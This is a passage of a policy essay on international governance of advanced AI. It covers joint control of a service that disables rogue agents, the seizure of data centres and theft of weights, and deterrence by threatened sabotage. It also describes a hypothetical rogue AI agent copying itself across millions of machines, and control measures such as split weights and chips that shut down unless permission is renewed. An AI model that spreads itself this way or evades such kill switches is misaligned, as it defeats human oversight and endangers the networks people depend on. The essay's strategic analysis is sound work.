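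A veto on the board protects the rival from being attacked with the system, but it also lets the rival block the system's use in defence. Suppose a rogue agent has spread to 1,000 machines, and the number doubles every hour. If the board takes 12 hours to agree on a response, the agent will be on about 4.1 million machines by then. The rival might delay because it suspects a trick, because it is embarrassed that the agent came from its own laboratory, or because the agent is doing more damage to the coalition than to the rival.

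Members can ease this conflict by authorising some responses in advance. Each could list which of its networks the service may act on and what it may do there. The rival might include its hospitals and power grid but exclude its armed forces, and allow the service to disconnect an infected machine but not to erase anything. If the service can then start within 15 minutes, the agent will have reached fewer than 1,200 machines. The permission could lapse after six hours unless the board renewed it.

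The coalition could still abuse this list, for example by planting an agent in the rival's power grid and using the agent as an excuse to disconnect the grid's computers. To limit the harm, the rival could cap the number of machines the service may disconnect at once and keep a switch that reconnects them immediately. The rival would still be taking a risk, but a smaller one than if the coalition could act alone anywhere.

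Advance permission also works poorly for emergencies nobody foresaw. If 20 emergencies occur in a decade and the list covers 18, the board has to debate only two, but those two may be the most dangerous because they were unexpected. Regular exercises would help the members decide faster and find gaps in the list. In an emergency the list does not cover, the coalition would have to defend its own networks while it waited for the board's decision.

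### Seizure and leaks

A state that hosts the project's data centres could seize them. In the Forethought plan, half of them would be in the United States. If a rival hosted a tenth and every host seized its share, the United States would end up with five times as much of the project's computing power as the rival. The 1946 solution of a strategic balance would require much more equal shares, but the coalition would be unlikely to want to send its rival that many chips.

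The host would also gain its advantage faster than in 1946, when Baruch thought a state might need up to a year to turn a seized plant into a source of bombs. A state that seized a data centre with a working model could start using the model within minutes. The Forethought plan would therefore encrypt the weights and give each founding member only a part, so that no founder could run the model from its own part alone. But the parts have to come together inside the chips when the model runs, so the host could copy them there unless the chips resisted tampering.

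A host could also cut the cables to stop other members from using their kill switches, so the chips would need to shut down unless every founder kept renewing permission. Any founder could then shut down everyone's hospital protection by refusing permission, so the members might set a different deadline for each service. The disabling service could stop after an hour without permission, while patching and DNA screening continued for 90 days.

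Joint projects also give more people the chance to steal secrets. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch Urenco subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that stopping determined states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. A joint project could get that help, but several of the governments providing it might also want to steal the weights.

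Members can limit what they share. Urenco, for example, operates a plant in New Mexico under an agreement that restricts American access to its centrifuge designs. A comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* notes that Intelsat shared all its technical information, whereas an AI project could share only some. The comment adds that countries in a joint project have less reason to develop their own frontier AI. That benefit may outweigh the harm from some leaks, but not from the leak of a model that can break into any network.

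### Too much power in one body

A joint body might become dangerous. Baruch wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse. An AI authority with the best models and a legal monopoly on training new ones could have a decisive strategic advantage over its members. Katzke and Futerman warn that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. Officials who controlled a joint system could have such power in every member state.

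Rules that require several signatures make it harder for one group to take over, but they offer less protection if the signatories conspire. The large powers might agree to use the system against a small country or against their own dissidents. Small members would need a way to block such uses that does not depend on their votes, such as holding the keys to their own networks. Courts and legislatures in each country would also need access to records of what the system had done there.

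Barnard and colleagues warned against giving the Authority any activity that security did not require. Signore Galilei draws a similar lesson from the failure of the 1946 plans, suggesting that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Both arguments favor putting only the coalition's disabling service under joint control and leaving patching and DNA screening to national governments. The joint body would then have a small staff, few secrets and no need to train the world's best models.

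This would leave the coalition's most capable flaw-finding models outside the arrangement, and a rival would still worry about them. But the coalition is more likely to accept a veto over one service than over its whole defence, and the rival would gain a say over the part it fears most.

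## Whether rivals would believe the signals

If the coalition gives its rival a veto over the disabling service, some of the rival's officials will take this as a sign of peaceful aims. Others will say the coalition must have a second service hidden somewhere, or that it is weaker than it looks and now is the time to press it.

Officials who reason in the second way hold a *bad-faith image* of their opponent. They attribute its hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to weakness or trickery, so nothing it does can improve their opinion of it. In 1962 the political scientist Ole Holsti published a study of this habit in John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State who discounted Khrushchev's troop cuts.

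An official can reach such a conclusion without making a logical error. In the earlier example, the rival put the chance that the coalition was aggressive at 0.3 and would fight if that chance was above 0.2. An official who thinks that half of all aggressive coalitions would copy a signal lowers his estimate to about 0.18 after seeing it. A colleague who thinks that 95 per cent would copy it lowers hers only to 0.29. They disagree about how often aggressive coalitions would copy the signal, and they can't resolve that by observing the signal itself.

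### What leaders and intelligence services look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, compares three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's aims. The first is that they rely on the adversary's actions that require sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. The second is that they rely on changes in its military strength. Yarhi-Milo's own explanation, *selective attention*, is that leaders notice what fits their beliefs and what is vivid, especially face-to-face meetings, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, usually weapons. She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases.

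President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, drew opposite conclusions from the same events. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia expel a Somali army in 1978, Brzezinski thought the intervention was part of a larger plan, while Vance thought it was opportunism. Carter agreed with Vance until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He said the invasion had changed his view of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. Yarhi-Milo thinks personal feeling played a part. Carter believed he had reached an understanding with Brezhnev in Vienna that June, and Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion insulted him. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

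Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, changed their minds about Soviet aims in the spring of 1988, when Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections. Reagan also gave weight to things that required little Soviet sacrifice. He liked Gorbachev, whom he met at four summits, and he was impressed when the Soviets began issuing exit permits to people on lists he had privately given them. But Caspar Weinberger, his Secretary of Defense until 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty on medium-range missiles nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims.

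American intelligence agencies changed their view later than Reagan did. In their joint estimates, they treated Gorbachev's proposals as tactics to relieve the Soviet economy and weaken Western support for new weapons. They did not revise their account of his aims until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

Leaders who trust their own impressions may do worse than the analysts. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that "here was a man who could be relied upon" once he had given his word. Some cabinet colleagues thought Hitler's broken promises were better evidence. Chamberlain gave up that trust only when Germany invaded Czechoslovakia the following March.

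All three cases concern Western democracies judging dictatorships, because Yarhi-Milo could not get adequate records from the other side. They are therefore weaker evidence about how Beijing or Moscow would judge a coalition of democracies. Her theory also can't predict when a particular leader will change his mind.

If the pattern does hold there, the coalition has to reassure both the rival's analysts and its leader. The analysts will count chips, and they will find more every year because the coalition is building up its defences. They will probably report growing hostility whatever the coalition's diplomats say, unless a ceiling on chips or an inspection changes the count. The leader may respond to something much smaller. If he mentioned at a summit that criminals had shut down a hospital in his home town, and the coalition's engineers had it running again the next morning, he might remember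 it for years. But an aggressive coalition would be just as willing to help, so his analysts would be right to tell him it proved little.

### The case for threatening sabotage

Some strategists would rather not depend on what rivals believe about each other's intentions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which no state would race to dominate others through AI because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The measures escalate from spying to secret tampering with training, open cyberattacks on power and cooling, missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think inspections, and eventually a joint off-switch, would make this standoff more stable.

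Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended the idea against its critics. Their argument has five main premises.

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that it might defeat even nuclear deterrence.
2. A small lead could become an overwhelming one through an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.
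3. Rivals cannot trust the leading state to use superintelligence peacefully, whatever assurances it gives.
4. Rivals will notice the danger in time and can sabotage the project, because it needs huge data centres and fragile supply chains.
5. The threat of sabotage will make the leading state more cautious and more willing to accept verification.

The first premise requires disabling every retaliatory weapon at once, which is a problem. The second requires a recursion that takes longer than days, so that rivals have time to respond, but less than decades, so that they can't keep up. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, but nobody has yet observed a full recursion.

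The third premise rules out reassurance, and it has the least support. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American promises. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that a rival would take no comfort from keys that it holds or chips that a third country can seize. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a better reason to doubt that reassurance would work, which is that the usual international pressures will no longer apply to a state with a decisive advantage. But he points out that such a state might still find it too expensive to subdue a rival, since it would lose trade and divert resources from its own growth.

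In estimating how likely this kind of deterrence is to operate, Delaney gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it. He gave a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent. Lowering each estimate by ten points gives 15 per cent, and raising each by ten points gives 39 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements about whether such deterrence will happen, not whether it would be safe.

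Critics have objected most to the fourth and fifth premises. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He expects each to watch the other with near paranoia, and doubts that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war or could say when it should attack.

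Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas an intelligence recursion would happen gradually inside private buildings. They have a better answer to the charge that their proposals would cause paranoia, which is that any race for superintelligence would cause it anyway.

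Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also keep its AI about as capable as the other's and make its data centres hard to destroy. He thinks the nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that a standing threat to attack first reverses that logic. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, just as the ABM Treaty kept cities exposed to retaliation.

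Which of them is right depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that nobody can gain total control at any single moment. In that case a fortified data centre is a sensible precaution. If he is wrong and a sudden leap is possible, the same fortifications could protect a bid for dominance, and a rival might attack before they were finished. The coalition can reduce this danger by letting inspectors in before it starts fortifying.

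### Doubtful rivals and feasible defences

Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss trust without considering whether a state could cultivate it. They think that reassurance can prevent a war without removing every doubt, and that it has to last only ten years if the rival expects to catch up by then.

This reply also assumes that rivals really are uncertain, which nobody has established. In the earlier example, three 50 per cent chances gave a 12.5 per cent risk of domination, just above the 10 per cent at which the rival would attack. If a more frightened rival puts each chance at 90 per cent, the risk rises to 73 per cent. Even if reassurance halves the chance that the leading state would want to dominate, the risk is still 36 per cent. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival this convinced.

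Mazarr offers some evidence that China is the more doubtful kind of rival. In early 2026, he wrote that most reports suggested Chinese experts saw a gradual competition and no approaching moment of strategic defeat. Beijing was alarmed by Mythos a few months later, so that view may already have changed.

The same doubts weaken the threat of sabotage. A government unsure whether it faces ruin will hesitate to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Reassurance and threats of sabotage are poor substitutes for each other, because reassurance works best on a rival that is undecided, while threats are most believable from one already convinced it faces ruin.

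Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that uncertainty should push states towards cooperation. He gives each side a score of 95 if both build only defences. A state that dominates gets 100 and its victim gets −100. If both seek domination, one gets 100 and the other −100, and neither knows in advance which it will be. On these figures, a state should choose to race for domination over mutual defence only if its chance of winning is above 97.5 per cent. AI is too unpredictable for any government to honestly claim such odds.

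The gap between 95 and 100 is small because Drexler expects advanced AI to make everyone rich, so a conqueror would gain little more. He concedes that the scores may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an adversary. If a government valued victory at 300 instead of 100, it would race with any chance of winning above about 49 per cent. Even on Drexler's scores, a state could gain 5 by secretly seeking domination while the other side cooperated. A chance of detection above 5 per cent would remove that temptation if exposure led back to a race with even odds.

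Drexler's argument also requires that each side can build defences that work and that the other can verify. He says governments overlook mutual defence because they assume it is technically impossible, and he expects advanced AI to make it possible by designing and producing defensive systems on a vast scale. Nobody has demonstrated this. If he is wrong, states have no safe option to cooperate on. If he is right but the technology arrives later than he expects, they must first get through a dangerous period.

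Drexler's advice about pressure is useful either way. He borrows a distinction from the strategist Thomas Schelling between a threat, which commits a state to punish others even though doing so would also hurt it, and a warning, which describes what will follow anyway. The coalition could warn its rival that a race might destroy both of them, which is less provocative than threatening to sabotage the rival's laboratories. Drexler expects some officials on the other side to agree already. The coalition can give officials like Shultz arguments to use with their colleagues, even if it never persuades those like Weinberger.

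### Side effects of reassurance

Reassurance might weaken deterrence if the rival takes a promise not to attack as a promise not to fight back. A rival official who already believes the coalition acts in bad faith is especially likely to make this mistake, because he sees concessions as weakness. The coalition should therefore state what it will still do if attacked, and any limits it sets on itself should leave it able to do so. For those who want the United States to stay ahead, Delaney recommends both reassuring China and committing to severe retaliation for sabotage.

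Allies may worry for the opposite reason. The month after Reagan discussed eliminating ballistic missiles at Reykjavik, Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David to make sure that nuclear deterrence would survive. A coalition member that borders the rival might be just as alarmed to learn that the disabling service can no longer enter the rival's military networks. The coalition could promise to suspend this limit if the rival attacked a member, but the exception would be easy to abuse. Patell and Guest note that the United States justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran partly as the defence of another country, and that a state could excuse domination in the same way. The coalition could reduce the risk by giving its exposed members better defences of their own.

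A rival may also exploit the coalition's wish to reassure it by making other demands. Once the coalition has deposited chips abroad as security for a promise of peace, the rival could ask that the same chips also secure a promise to end export controls or abandon an ally. A state that can't bind itself can give that as an excuse to refuse, but a good commitment device removes the excuse. Patell and Guest suggest favouring devices that work only for reasonable promises, such as respect for sovereignty. A key to the rival's own networks meets this test much better than a deposit does, because the rival can use the key only to keep the service out.

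Finally, a safeguard may reveal that a new weapon is near, because a government that suddenly restricts the use of AI-derived weapons probably has a reason. In the example with three even chances, suppose the restriction halves the rival's estimate that the coalition would want to dominate it, from 50 to 25 per cent, but raises its estimates that a decisive advantage is possible and that the coalition could gain one, each from 50 to 70 per cent. The risk falls only from 12.5 to 12.25 per cent, and the rival still attacks.

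Patell and Guest think the benefits of such rules probably outweigh this danger, because a rule about new weapons is weak evidence of anything as extreme as a decisive advantage. The coalition can weaken that evidence further by adopting its rules early, before it has anything to hide, and by including them in routine reviews of military policy.

### A combined package

The coalition can combine the measures so that each one supports the next. Inspectors can use the notices to decide what to look at, and the rival can use the inspections to check the limits. The limits make it safer to share the patching service, and engineers who have worked together on patches will find it easier to run a joint project.

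| Step | What the coalition does | Doubt it mainly answers | What the rival does in return | If either side stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Announces tests and deployments, and reports escaped agents | What the system can do now | Gives the same notices | The other treats unannounced activity as suspect, but keeps the emergency line open |
| **Inspection** | Opens the disabling service and lets inspectors count its chips | What it can do now | Opens matching sites | The other suspends its own visits and relies on satellites and spies |
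| **Limits** | Gives network owners the keys and accepts a ceiling on chips | How fast its owner could convert it | Accepts similar limits and promises not to sabotage data centres | The limits stay in force for a year, while the other prepares |
| **Access** | Supplies sealed copies of the patching model | What a stronger owner will want | Shares disease samples and discloses software flaws | Updates and samples end, but each side keeps what it has |
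| **Shared control** | Gives the rival a veto over the use of the disabling service on its networks | What a stronger owner will want | Gives the coalition a veto over any similar service of its own | Each side may use its service only on its own networks |

The weakness of this order is that it addresses the most frightening doubt last. If each of the five steps took eight months, the package would take 40 months. A rival that expected the coalition to gain a decisive advantage in 24 months would by then have seen notices, inspections and limits, but nothing that addressed what the coalition might want once it was stronger. The two sides should therefore negotiate all the steps at once and bring small parts of the later ones forward. For example, the coalition could disclose a few valuable software flaws in the first month, while that would still be a sacrifice.

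Patell and Guest hope that several weak steps will together convince a rival. The steps may do so, but only if an aggressive coalition would be likely to refuse at different points. Suppose it would decide on each of the five steps separately, with an 80 per cent chance of copying each one. The rival's estimate of the probability of aggression would fall from 0.3 to 0.18 after three steps, which is low enough to prevent war, and to about 0.12 after all five. But if the aggressive coalition decides once, at the start, whether to take all the steps, the rival learns nothing from the later ones and its estimate stays at about 0.26. A defensive coalition should therefore rely most on steps that would restrain even an aggressive government, such as keys that the rival holds and a veto that the hardware enforces.

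Without the rules for stopping, one failure could end the whole package. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia abandoned START II. Under the package, if the rival turned away inspectors, the coalition would suspend the rival's visits to coalition sites and leave everything else in place. A government might stop a step for reasons unrelated to war, such as an election or a spy scandal, and could use the emergency line to explain. If it stopped several steps at once and would not say why, the other side should assume the worst and prepare during the year in which the limits still applied.

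The rival may also refuse the package from the start. The coalition could still announce its tests, disclose flaws and give the rival the keys to its own networks, because none of these steps requires the rival's agreement. But the coalition should hold back the chip ceiling and the sealed copies until the rival offers something in return.
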